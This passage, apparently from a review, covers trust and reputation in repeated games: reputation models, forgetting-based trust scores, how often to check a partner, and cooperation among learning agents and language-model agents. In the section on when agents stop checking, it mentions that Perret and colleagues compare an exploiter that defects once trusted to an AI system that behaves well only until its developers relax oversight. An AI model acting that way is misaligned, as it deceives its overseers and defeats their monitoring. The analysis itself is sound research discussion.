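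In this equilibrium, a strategic owner cannot simply always cheat or never cheat. If buyers expected it always to cheat, one good delivery would convince them that it was honest, so it would have a strong incentive to deliver well. If they expected it never to cheat, they would trust it again straight after a poor delivery, so it would have nothing to lose by cheating.

Custom orders recover faster than belief in this example. If the owner is very patient, buyers place custom orders about 47% of the time just after a poor delivery, and every time after a single good one. Buyers are willing to do this because good parts are 50% likely throughout, which makes the two kinds of order equally attractive. Trust returns more slowly in Phelan's original model. A government gains more by confiscating when more households produce, so it has to expect more from each step in its recovery than from the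 last, and production rises gradually.

In Phelan's model, governments betray trust erratically, and those that did so recently are more likely to do it again. This happens even if changes of government are very rare, as long as some occur. If types were fixed, a patient opportunistic government would imitate a trustworthy one forever. Regaining full trust takes longer when honest replacements are rarer. In the supplier example, if only one new owner in fifty were honest, it would take nine good deliveries instead of five to raise the belief that the owner is honest above one half.

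These cycles depend on everyone responding only to the current belief. Phelan describes another equilibrium in which households produce nothing for a fixed time after a betrayal and then trust the government fully. Any later betrayal restarts this probation, so a patient enough government never confiscates once households trust it. Agents who can agree on a probation may do better than agents who rely on their beliefs alone.

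Phelan also acknowledges that trust sometimes falls before any betrayal. The model does not allow for this. If households could see that a government was running short of money, they would presumably trust it less, much as a partner's financial trouble can undermine cooperation in a cartel.

### How rare replacement can make a reputation permanent

Replacement makes any one record less informative, but it also prevents buyers from ever becoming certain that a supplier is strategic. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, use this to respond to the result that reputations wear out. Let r be the chance that a supplier is replaced in each round and h the chance that a replacement is honest. However bad the supplier's record, buyers must believe there is at least an rh chance that an honest owner has just taken over. A patient enough supplier can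 build a new reputation from even this small belief.

Their guarantee limits how far buyers' forecasts can be from an honest supplier's behaviour, on average, while the supplier acts honestly. After any history, the limit is

−(1 − γ) ln(rh) − ln(1 − r).

The first term arises because the supplier must convince buyers who may start with a belief as low as rh. The second comes from the doubt that each possible replacement adds. As the sum approaches 0, the payoff the supplier can count on approaches 2, which is what it would earn if buyers knew it was honest. The table uses h = 0.2.

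| Discount factor γ | Chance of replacement r | Limit on forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 0.072 |
| 0.99 | 1 in a million | 0.154 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in a million | 0.0015 |

In the second row, rarer replacement weakens the guarantee because a disgraced supplier has to start from a much lower belief and is no more patient than before. In the third row, the supplier is also more patient, and the guarantee becomes much stronger.

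Whether the guarantee survives therefore depends on how γ and r change together. If γ stays fixed while r shrinks to zero, the lowest possible belief also falls to zero and the guarantee disappears, as in the case that Cripps and colleagues studied. If γ approaches 1 fast enough that (1 − γ) ln r also goes to zero as r shrinks, the guarantee holds after every history. Ekmekci and colleagues note that this happens when the game is played very frequently. For example, a supplier that delivers every day instead of every year has less reason to discount the next delivery and is less likely to change hands before it.

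A permanent reputation in this sense protects the supplier's income, but not necessarily its buyers. In the monthly delivery example, a very patient strategic owner can expect to average about 1.95 a round over its time in charge, even if it has just cheated. Meanwhile, its buyers face a 50% chance of poor parts until they have seen five good deliveries in a row.

Replacement can also make a supplier more reliable if the supplier fears being mistaken for an incompetent one. Mailath and Samuelson describe a competent firm that can make a costly effort, but whose customers worry that it may be an inept type that never does. Customers see only whether the product turned out well. Without replacement, they could become so sure the firm is competent that a bad result would barely change their minds, and effort would no longer be worth the cost. In a simple version where behaviour depends only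 on customers' beliefs, the firm therefore never makes an effort. If an inept owner might take over at any time, customers never become completely sure, so each result continues to matter and the firm can keep making an effort as long as the cost is low.

### Short memories and cleared records

Buyers who see only part of a seller's past also remain uncertain about its type. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which buyers see only the last K actions. After cheating, a strategic seller chooses at random between behaving well and cheating again until it has behaved well K times in a row. By then its reputation has recovered and buyers see a spotless record, but it always cheats next, and the process starts again.

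In a model by Mehmet Ekmekci, buyers see only the latest rating from an agency that observes the seller's results. After a low rating, buyers withhold custom orders for a while, and a high rating does not reveal enough for them to identify the seller's type. The seller can then keep its reputation permanently, and in equilibrium it works hard whenever it is not being punished. Hiding the details of a seller's record can therefore help sustain its reputation, as long as bad results still have consequences.

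*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) shows that erasing records of cheating harms cooperation. In its model, each agent deals with one partner as a newcomer and another as a veteran, then leaves. A newcomer that cheats a cooperating veteran gets a mark that its next partner can see. Honest agents cooperate with anyone whose record is clear, so strategic newcomers have a reason to keep theirs clear. If marks sometimes disappear before the next deal, cheating becomes more attractive, and if they always disappear, every strategic newcomer cheats.

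A larger share of honest agents makes cooperation easier to reach in this model but does not ensure it. If cheating a cooperator yields three times as much as mutual cooperation and 55% of agents are honest, strategic newcomers may all cooperate or all defect, depending on what they expect of one another. The tipping point comes when they expect about 45% of strategic newcomers to cooperate with a partner whose record is clear. If 60% of agents are honest, the tipping point falls to about 24%.

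A clear record is also weaker evidence of honesty when agents have a stronger incentive to keep it clear. If 60% of agents are honest and every strategic newcomer cheats when it can, a veteran with a clear record is honest with probability 0.79. If every strategic newcomer cooperates to protect its record, all veterans have clear records, and the probability is only 0.6. The other 40% will cheat in their last deal.

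## How should an agent track a partner that may change?

In the models of hidden changes of owner, buyers know how often a new owner takes over and how a dishonest one would behave, so they can work out exactly what each delivery implies. A purchasing program rarely has either piece of information. It must use its record of good and bad deliveries to decide how far to rely on the supplier next month.

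### The beta reputation score

One common method is the beta reputation score. If a supplier has made g good deliveries and d bad ones,

score = (g + 1)/(g + d + 2).

A supplier with no record scores 1/2. After one good delivery it scores 2/3, and after eighteen good and two bad it scores 0.86. The score is named after the beta distribution, which gives how likely each possible rate of good deliveries is, given the counts. The 1 added to the good deliveries and the 2 added to the total come from treating every rate as equally likely at the start. On that assumption, the score is the chance that the next delivery will be good.

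The formula also treats the supplier's rate as fixed. Suppose a supplier makes 50 good deliveries, and then a new owner takes over and ships only bad parts. The score is 0.98 at the handover and drops below one half only after 51 bad deliveries, when they outnumber the good ones. A supplier with a longer good record could ship bad parts for even longer before its score fell that low.

A forgetting factor f, between 0 and 1, shortens the delay. Before adding each new delivery, the program multiplies both g and d by f. With f = 0.9, a delivery from ten rounds ago counts for about a third of a new one, and g + d can never exceed 1/(1 − f), or 10. After 50 good deliveries, g is 9.95 and the score is 0.92. After n bad deliveries in a row, g is 9.95 × 0.9ⁿ and d is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). d exceeds g once 0.9ⁿ falls below 0.501, which first happens at n = 7.

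The score at which a buyer should give up depends on the payoffs, and is not always one half. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the buyer breaks even at a score of 1/3. The score falls below 1/3 after 102 bad deliveries without forgetting, or 12 with forgetting, and the buyer loses 1 on each of them.

Forgetting makes the score noisier for a partner that has not changed. The last two columns below describe a supplier after 500 deliveries, each with an independent 90% chance of being good.

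| Forgetting factor f | Bad deliveries needed to fall below 1/2 after 50 good ones | Average score of the steady supplier | Standard deviation of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 51 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 34 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The average falls because a program that keeps forgetting never collects enough evidence to outweigh its starting assumption. At f = 0.7, two bad deliveries in a row push the score below one half. The steady supplier will have such a run about once every 110 deliveries, so a buyer with monthly orders would wrongly drop it roughly once in nine years. That may be acceptable for screws, but much less so for a specialist part with only one good source.

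Choosing f therefore means guessing how often partners change. To avoid relying on one guess, a program can keep two scores, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. After 50 good deliveries and two bad ones, the score with f = 0.99 is still 0.93, while the score with f = 0.7 has dropped to 0.49. A gap that wide is a good reason to inspect the next delivery, but not enough to cancel the contract.

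### FIRE and its four sources of evidence

A buyer's own experience builds up slowly, so designers of trust models have long looked for other evidence to add to it. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a model called FIRE for systems that agents can join and leave as they please. It combines four sources:

- the agent's own dealings with the partner
- rules based on roles, such as trusting any agent with the same owner
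- reports from witnesses who have dealt with the partner
- references that the partner itself collects from past customers and shows to new ones.

A partner will show only its best references, so they make it look better than it is. But an agent can get them quickly. In one of Huynh's tests, agents that used references did better after five interactions than agents relying on their own experience did after more than a hundred.

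In FIRE, an agent rates each interaction from −1 to +1 and takes a weighted average of the ratings. A rating's weight shrinks exponentially with age. Under the default settings, a rating from five rounds ago counts half as much as a new one, which is the same as a forgetting factor of about 0.87 for agents that interact every round. FIRE also estimates how reliable each average is, and gives it less weight if it rests on few or old ratings or if the ratings disagree.

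Huynh tested FIRE in a simulated market where 45 of the 100 providers were bad and five were erratic. Consumers who chose at random lost about 1 unit per interaction. Consumers using FIRE gained about 6 when some providers left and others replaced them, or when providers drifted in quality. They gained about 4 when providers sometimes switched to a completely different standard of service. When all these changes happened at once, consumers using FIRE still gained between 4 and 5, while those using a centralised rating system called SPORAS did little better than those who chose at random. SPORAS had far more ratings, but it didn't separate a consumer's own experience from other consumers'. All the agents in these tests reported honestly.

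Change makes it harder to tell which reports are honest. FIRE compares a witness's report with what the agent then experiences, and treats the witness as a liar if the difference is too large. But if a provider has just got worse, an honest report of its earlier service will look like a lie. Huynh therefore let the agent adjust the permitted difference to the typical variation among the providers it has met. The agent also learns to weight each source by how well it predicted past interactions, and assumes that an unfamiliar witness is as credible as the average witness it knows.

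An agent using FIRE does not learn how fast to forget. Huynh left that setting to the designer, reasoning that it depends on the unit of time in each application. So although the agent can discover that its witnesses have become unreliable, it cannot discover that its partners now change every three rounds instead of every three hundred.

### Providers that grade themselves

*A Biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that forgetting old data at a fixed rate is ineffective because agents change at different speeds and times. It proposes that providers track their own performance instead. A customer broadcasts a task, and each provider decides whether it is good enough to accept the task. Each provider estimates its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1, which it raises after good feedback and lowers after bad. In the 2025 version, a provider also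 classifies itself as bad straight after a job if its performance falls below a threshold.

In simulations, the new version did better than FIRE when providers switched between standards of service, which had been the most damaging change for both models in earlier tests. FIRE remained competitive when the environment changed in extreme ways. An advantage of the approach is that a provider can take its record along when it moves to a new network.

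However, the simulations assume that agents are willing and honest. The method suits a supplier whose machine has worn out and who doesn't want to ship bad parts. A self-interested supplier who profits from bad parts has no reason to lower its own rating, so the method doesn't help with the problem that makes trust difficult between competing agents.

### Should bad news count for more?

With a forgetting factor, trust recovers as quickly as it falls. After 50 bad deliveries, seven good ones bring the score back above one half, so a supplier who knows this can cheat for a while, behave well until the score recovers, and then cheat again. One response is to make trust fall faster than it rises.

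Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, do this for "coopetition", in which firms cooperate and compete at the same time. Their model tracks the current level of trust, T, and the damage left by past violations, R, both between 0 and 1. Each round yields a signal s, which is positive if the partner did more than expected and negative if it did less. With their typical settings, and leaving out a term for how heavily one firm depends on the other, the rules are:

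- After a positive signal, T rises by 0.1 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R).
- After a negative signal, T falls by 0.3 × |s| × T, and R rises by 0.6 × |s| × (1 − R).
- In every round, R loses 3% of its previous value.

Suppose T is 0.9 and R is 0, and the partner commits the worst violation the model allows. T drops to 0.63 and R jumps to 0.6. Even if the partner then cooperates as fully as the model allows, T takes 23 rounds to return to 0.9, compared with 13 without the lasting damage.

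This makes hit-and-run cheating less attractive, but it also penalizes honest partners heavily for occasional slips. If a partner fails badly in a random tenth of rounds and cooperates fully in the rest, R averages about two thirds and T stays around one half, whereas a beta score without forgetting would settle at 0.9.

The factor of three between 0.3 and 0.1 is the model's 3:1 ratio, which Pant and Yu take from psychological research on how people lose trust. There is also a purely statistical reason to give bad news more weight. In the earlier example, good parts pass a test 90% of the time and poor parts 50%. Suppose the buyer wonders whether a supplier always ships good parts or always ships poor ones. A pass multiplies the odds in the supplier's favour by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a failure divides them by 0.5/0.1, or 5, so one failure cancels about 2.7 passes.

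This is close to three only by coincidence. If good parts passed 99% of the time and poor parts 80%, one failure would cancel about 14 passes. If the rates were 90% and 10%, one failure would cancel exactly one pass. The right ratio depends on how much each pass or failure reveals about the partner, so no single number will suit every partner.

### What the coopetition model has established

Pant and Yu ran their model with 78,125 combinations of settings, five values for each of seven parameters. They report that the bias against bad news emerged robustly, with a median ratio of 3.0 and a mean of 3.47. But this ratio is the speed of losing trust divided by the speed of gaining it, and both speeds are settings they chose. The five values for each speed give a median of 3 and a mean of 3.48 without a simulation, so the result isn't evidence for the ratio.

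In the equations, R only slows the recovery of trust (T), because T keeps rising as long as R is below 1. The paper also describes R as a ceiling on recovery, but in the simulations, trust had typically reached 111% of its level before the violation after 35 rounds of renewed cooperation.

The only real-world test is the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan from 1999 to 2025. In the simulation, trust rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, falls to 0.15 after the alliance's leader, Carlos Ghosn, was arrested in 2018, and recovers to 0.45. Pant and Yu scored the simulation 49 out of 60 (81.7%) on a scale they designed themselves.

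Nobody had measured trust between the two companies, so the simulated figures could not be compared with real ones. Pant and Yu chose the model's settings from the same history it was supposed to reproduce, and they also entered how cooperative the firms were in each phase. Fifteen of the points were for trust rising in cooperative phases and falling in the crisis, which the equations more or less guarantee. Five more were for trust falling at least 1.5 times as fast as it rose, but Pant and Yu had already set that ratio at 3.

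The exercise shows that a few simple rules can produce a plausible outline of a long alliance, with a slow rise, a sudden collapse and a partial recovery. Many other rules could probably do the same. Pant and Yu acknowledge that the model explains events after the fact. They suggest setting it up with data from the alliance's first decade and testing it on what followed, which would be a much better test. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) have since built the 3:1 ratio into a platform for training agents, citing the same 81.7% as support.

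### How often to check

All these scores rely on the agent learning how each round went. If it has to give something up to find out, it must also decide how often to check.

Suppose a check costs k, the partner turns bad with a small chance h in each round, and every bad round that goes unnoticed costs L. If the agent checks every n rounds, it spends k/n a round on checks. A partner that turns bad will do so, on average, about halfway between two checks and get away with roughly n/2 bad rounds. The expected loss is therefore about hLn/2 a round, and the total cost is

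k/n + hLn/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2k/(hL)).

In the donation game with c = 1, an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector loses 1 point a round compared with walking away, so L = 1. The first row below assumes that each check lowers the agent's payoff by a quarter of a point and that the partner starts defecting once in a hundred rounds on average.

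| Situation | k | h | L | Best interval in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Partner four times as likely to turn bad | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Checks four times as expensive | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 14.1 |
| Stakes ten times as high | 0.25 | 0.01 | 10 | 2.2 |

In the starting case, checks and losses together reduce the agent's payoff by about 0.07 a round if it checks every seventh round, compared with about 0.26 if it checks every round. The agent can also be fairly wrong about h without losing much more, because the best checking rate is proportional to the square root of h. If the true chance is four times what the agent assumed, it checks half as often as it should, and its total loss from checks and missed changes is 25% higher than necessary.

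The rule assumes that a partner goes bad by accident, like a machine wearing out. But a supplier who knows the buyer tests every seventh delivery can ship good parts on the seventh and poor ones on the other six. The buyer can avoid this by checking at random, but will then take longer on average to notice that a partner has turned bad. In the starting case, the best rate of random checking is one round in five, and switching to it raises the total cost from 0.07 to 0.10 a round.

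Random checks can also deter cheating. Suppose the buyer plays grim but checks each delivery only with probability p. Cheating once saves the supplier c and, with probability p, loses it all future cooperation, so honesty is the better choice if

p > c(1 − γ)/(γ(b − c)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the buyer needs to check only about one delivery in 18, but at γ = 0.5 it needs to check more than half. An agent that sees its partner's horizon shortening should therefore check more often, even if the partner has done nothing wrong.

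### When agents stop checking

These calculations take the partner's options as given. Evolutionary models instead test whether agents that check less do well in a population where others are ready to exploit them.

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, added two strategies to a population of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players. The first, the trusting cooperator, plays tit-for-tat and checks its partner's move every round until the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected. It then cooperates and checks only one round in four, at random, but returns to tit-for-tat for good if it catches a defection. The second, the exploiter mentioned earlier, defects for good once its partner trusts it.

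Games lasted 50 rounds on average, with a benefit of cooperation (b) of 2 and a cost (c) of 1. Successful strategies spread by imitation. Every check cost 0.25, and tit-for-tat had to check in every round. The trusting cooperator was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3. Adding the two new strategies also increased cooperation, even when a check cost almost as much as cooperating. At that point tit-for-tat is too costly, and most of the population would defect without the trusting strategy.

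The best rate of checking lay between the extremes, and the payoffs in a game of 50 rounds suggest why.

| Chance of a check once trust is established | Saved on checks with an honest partner | Rounds an exploiter defects before the agent notices |
|---|---|---|
| Every round (tit-for-tat) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 8.8 | 4 |
| 1 in 25 | 11.3 | 21 |

Checking one round in four instead of every round saves a lot and exposes the agent to three more bad rounds. Cutting checks further, to one round in 25, saves only another 2.5 points and exposes it to 17 more. When checks took little effort and trusting agents were careless, adding the trust-based strategies reduced cooperation, and exploiters flourished in conditions where plain tit-for-tat would have kept them out.

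Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs while leaving the cost of a check unchanged. In games of about 20 rounds, trusting cooperators did best at medium stakes. At very low stakes, checking wasn't worth its cost, and unconditional defectors took over. At a thousand times the usual stakes, exploiters dominated and trusting cooperators almost vanished, because a short game left too few rounds to recover the losses from being exploited a few times. In longer games, trusting cooperators remained the most common even at high stakes.

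The collapse at very high stakes is probably due partly to how the model is built. Under the square-root rule, an agent with a thousand times as much to lose should check about thirty times as often, but these agents still check one round in four. The exploiters are also unrealistically well informed, because they know exactly when a partner has begun to trust them. Han and colleagues describe this as the worst case for trust.

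Perret and colleagues extended the model to other social dilemmas and found that trusting strategies helped most where the temptation to defect was high. Checking in one round in 25 instead of one in four increased cooperation in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents can apparently check their partners less often when those partners have less to gain by cheating.

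Trust was more useful when agents sometimes defected by accident. A trusting cooperator checks its partner's moves in only some rounds, so it misses most accidental defections and avoids most of the feuds that tit-for-tat starts. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting strategies raised cooperation most when agents defected by accident in 2% to 3% of rounds. But if a trusting cooperator checks in a round when its partner defects by accident, it loses its trust for the rest of the game.

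Perret and colleagues point out that real trust can recover, and that allowing for this might support more cooperation or enable new kinds of exploitation. They also fixed the trust threshold and the rate of checking, so the model does not show which values would evolve. No partner in either model really changes. The exploiter planned its betrayal from the first round, and Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well only until its developers relax their oversight. An honest partner that later acquires new goals would look the same to the agent checking it, but the number of such partners would depend on the environment and not on how much exploiters gain.

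A little evidence suggests that people behave like the trusting cooperator. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with a repeated Trust Game in which investors had to pay to learn what the trustee had done. Investors checked less when checking cost more, and less in later rounds.

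## Do agents that learn come to cooperate, and does it last?

Learning agents change their own rules as they play, unlike the agents in the evolutionary models, which follow fixed rules while only the number of agents using each rule changes. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, an agent tries different actions, receives a payoff after each one, and gradually favors actions that have led to high payoffs.

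Suppose the buyer's program is learning when to pay and the supplier's program is learning when to ship good parts. Whenever one program updates, what the other has learned about it goes out of date. Each program therefore faces a changing environment even if the payoffs and rules stay the same. Standard learning algorithms often fail in such settings because they assume an environment that does not change, as *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains.

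### Why simple learners defect

Suppose two programs play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and both start by cooperating half the time. Cooperating then earns 0.5 on average and defecting earns 1.5, so both programs shift towards defecting. Once each cooperates only one time in ten, cooperating earns −0.7 and defecting earns 0.3. Defecting still earns 1 more, so the shift continues until both always defect. Each program's average payoff falls from 1 to 0, even though each kept shifting towards the action that earned it more.

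In a repeated game, the programs could in principle learn a strategy such as win-stay, lose-shift. But a simple learner treats its partner's current strategy as fixed, so it ignores how its own moves affect what the partner learns.

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues studied learners in sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating is a pattern of behaviour over time, such as leaving enough apples on a tree for more to grow. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) define these dilemmas as ones in which everyone prefers mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to cooperating alone. An agent must also gain by defecting when most others cooperate (greed), when most others defect (fear), or in both cases. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that self-interested learners in social dilemmas often reached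 outcomes that were poor for everyone.

### Shaping a partner's learning

One response is to build agents that allow for their partner's learning. The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Let V(x, y) be an agent's payoff when it plays strategy x and its partner plays y. A simple learner changes x in whatever direction raises V(x, y). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

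V(x, y + Δy(x)),

where Δy(x) is the partner's next learning step, which depends on x. If defecting now would teach the partner to defect, the LOLA agent counts that as a cost.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it needs to know how the partner learns, its calculations are noisy, and it considers only its immediate effect on the partner. LOLA can also be inconsistent, because an agent that assumes its partner is a simple learner may be facing another LOLA agent.

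Weis and colleagues found that agents can learn to cooperate without this machinery if they train with varied partners. Their agents played 100-round games of prisoner's dilemma, half of them against another learner and half against a partner with a fixed, randomly chosen strategy. The agents had to infer which kind of partner they faced from its moves. The learners came to cooperate with one another, but when they trained only against another learner, they ended in mutual defection.

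The explanation that Weis and colleagues give has three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game, because the best reply to one partner is a poor reply to another.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. Its partner can make cooperating its best reply while cooperating less in return and keeping most of the gains.
3. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and both end up cooperating.

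Telling the agents who their partner was also led to mutual defection. They no longer had to adapt to their partner's moves, so the partner could not influence them by changing those moves. Being willing to adapt thus exposes an agent to exploitation, but it also gives others a reason to cooperate with it.

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, shows that an agent may treat different learners very differently. They trained a learning rule against copies of itself, simple learners and partners that almost always made the same move. Once trained, the rule adjusts the agent's strategy after each 20-round match, based only on what the agent has seen. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents both cooperated in 93% of rounds over 50 matches, and in almost all rounds by the end. Against a simple learner, DUOS cooperated in about half of the rounds at first but in only 16% by the last match,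 when the simple learner cooperated in 93%.

DUOS achieved this by changing its behaviour over time. When Lee and colleagues made it play its final strategy from the first match, the simple learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. So a buyer who watched two such agents trade honestly with each other would learn little about how either would treat a simpler program.

Exploiters can also harm themselves. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. When two older methods played against DUOS, neither side would yield, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the older methods had mainly learned to exploit simple learners. In a more complex game played on a grid, however, DUOS learned much like an ordinary learner and did not shape its partners.

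### Which strategies survive learning

Geng and colleagues' September 2026 analysis, the source of several of the thresholds for γ in earlier sections, is mainly about learning. It provides a test of whether learners can settle on a given set of strategies. The test assumes that every agent follows its strategy. For each situation an agent can observe, it compares the long-run payoff of the prescribed move with that of every alternative, assuming that everyone follows their strategies afterwards. If the prescribed move is strictly best for every agent in every situation, learners that start close to these strategies will return to them. If another move is better in any situation, learners cannot settle on these strategies.

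The test applies to two main families of reinforcement learning. In one, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff of each move in each situation. It normally makes the move with the highest estimate, but in a fraction ε of rounds it explores by choosing at random.

Tit-for-tat fails this test. A learner whose partner plays tit-for-tat does best by always cooperating if γ is above c/b and by always defecting if γ is below c/b.

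Grim and win-stay, lose-shift can both pass, but exploration affects them differently. The table applies Geng and colleagues' formulas to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Exploration rate ε | Grim is stable if γ is | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if γ is |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | above 0.33 | above 0.50 |
| 0.01 | between 0.34 and 0.995 | above 0.51 |
| 0.1 | between 0.39 and 0.97 | above 0.65 |
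| 0.2 | between 0.46 and 0.96 | above 0.89 |
| 0.3 | between 0.56 and 0.99 | no value is enough |

Grim has an upper limit on patience because a very patient agent would not keep defecting after cooperation broke down. It would do better to keep cooperating until its partner happened to cooperate too while exploring, which would restore cooperation.

In the simulations, agents with a γ of 0.999 started out defecting and learned win-stay, lose-shift. People in noisy laboratory games seldom play this strategy, so these learners are probably a poor guide to how people learn. In the game with a rich and a poor state, learners came to cooperate in both states.

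Always defecting also passes the test, so something has to push agents out of it. In these simulations, that happened by chance. The agents update their estimates after each batch of rounds, and a small batch can be unrepresentative enough to make cooperation look better for a while. In a stag hunt, agents stopped always defecting sooner when the batches were smaller.

The same luck can also end cooperation, and whether it starts or ends cooperation more often depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt that Geng and colleagues used, the payoff is 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Cooperating therefore has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In such games, learners that rarely explore leave defection more often than they leave cooperation. If defecting had the higher average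 payoff against such a partner, they would spend most of their time defecting.

Cooperation can also last while agents change strategies. In another simulation, agents learned to choose among whole strategies instead of single moves. They first always defected, then moved to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat. After that they kept cycling between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move, but almost every move was still cooperative.

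### Cooperation that comes from exploring too little

Learners can even cooperate where cooperation never pays, as in the donation game without any memory of earlier rounds. Geng and colleagues show that two identical Q-learners can cooperate most of the time in this game if they start with high enough estimates and

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.42.

This happens because the agents update their estimates of the payoffs from cooperating and defecting at different speeds. While both agents are cooperating, they seldom try defecting, so the estimate for defecting changes slowly. If defecting starts to look better, both switch to it at about the same time. Their payoffs collapse, and the estimate for defecting falls quickly. They now seldom try cooperating, so the estimate for cooperating still reflects the time when both cooperated. Cooperating soon looks better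 again, and both return to it. In effect, each agent compares cooperating with a cooperator to defecting against a defector, when it should compare the two moves against the same partner.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the formula implies that cooperating is the preferred move about 97% of the time when ε is 0.1 and 67% when ε is 0.4. Once ε passes a threshold just above 0.42, this kind of cooperation disappears and only mutual defection is stable.

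The derivation assumes two learners with the same starting estimates, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a good reason to be wary of simulations in which learners cooperate. A researcher could rerun one with more exploration, or pair a trained agent with a partner whose behaviour is fixed. If the agent then learns to defect, its earlier cooperation was probably a mistake it had not yet had the chance to discover.

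### Emergent Trust Learning

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, add a measure of trust to an ordinary learner. They call the method Emergent Trust Learning, or ETL. Each agent keeps a trust score, T, between −1 and 1. After every step, the score changes by

αs − βd + λ(T̄ − T).

Here s measures how favourable the latest outcome was, d measures harm or unfairness, and T̄ is a smoothed long-run average of the score. The weights α, β and λ set how strongly trust responds to good outcomes, to bad outcomes and to its own history. The agent mostly uses what it has learned when trust is high and the situation seems stable, and explores more when trust fluctuates.

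ETL agents don't need to know who their partners are, because each agent's trust score depends only on what happens to that agent. This makes the method usable among strangers, but the score is closer to a general sense of how things are going than to trust in a particular partner. For example, an agent whose food disappears trusts all the others less, including agents that took none of it.

The main test is the Tower game, in which four agents live in a tower, one per floor. A platform with four units of food starts at the top and stops at each floor, where the agent can take zero, one or two units. Everyone can survive if each agent takes one. If they all try to take two, the agents on the top two floors get all the food. The agents move to random floors after each round, and their payoff is the food they eat, with a penalty for starving.

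An agent in this game can gain by being greedy when the others are not. If the other three always take one unit, a greedy agent gets two units on any of the top three floors and one on the bottom floor, an average of 1.75 a round. If all four are greedy, each averages one unit a round, the same as if they all took one unit, but goes hungry about half the time.

With ETL, more than 90% of episodes succeeded throughout training, while two standard learning methods never achieved stable cooperation. Success was high from the start, so this experiment shows that ETL can maintain cooperation but gives little evidence about whether agents can learn it. In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues forced all the agents to be greedy for 200 episodes, almost none of which succeeded, and then let them learn. The success rate rose above 90% again after about 3,000 episodes, roughly 15 times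 the length of the greedy period.

The comparison in the Tower is weak. Both rival methods were simple textbook learners that stored their estimates in a table and explored at a fixed rate of 10%. ETL adds memory and a changing exploration rate as well as trust, so any of the three could explain its advantage. The comparison also left out methods that shape their partners' learning. The designer chooses what counts as a good outcome, which can include how much food or other shared resource is left, so the trust score may steer an agent towards restraint even when its payoff is purely selfish.

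ETL also reduces exploration whenever trust is steady. Geng and colleagues' result suggests that this could preserve cooperation by keeping agents from discovering that greed benefits them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether it does.

In a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, an ETL agent cooperated with tit-for-tat and gradually withdrew from partners that cooperated at first and then defected. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points a round, and the ETL agent scored more than 2.5 a round in a larger share of its games than any other strategy did. The other entrants followed simple, fixed rules, so the tournament did not test ETL against partners that learn.

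### Language models with a shared resource

Simple learners need thousands of rounds to change their behaviour, but agents built on language models can adjust within a single game by reading a record of what has happened, without any change to the model.

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, an early test of whether a group of language-model agents can preserve a shared renewable resource, such as a fishery. Most groups failed, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports a similar test in which groups of smaller models soon exhausted a scarce resource, whether they were instructed to be selfish or altruistic. When the resource was plentiful, altruistic groups sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

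Guo and colleagues' OpenSocialJax, from October 2026, adds rules that the agents must discover for themselves. Five agents move around a map for up to 400 steps, which make up one trial. Each agent sees only nearby cells and its own score, and it cannot talk to the others. It keeps notes, and carries a short list of lessons into the next trial. The map and hidden rules stay the same for five trials. There are two games:

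- In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating. To clean, an agent must combine tools in the right order, and the order is hidden. There are about 58 million possible sets of rules.
- In OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples still hang nearby. The value of an apple and how fast it regrows depend on its colour and ripeness in hidden ways, with about 60 million possible sets of rules.

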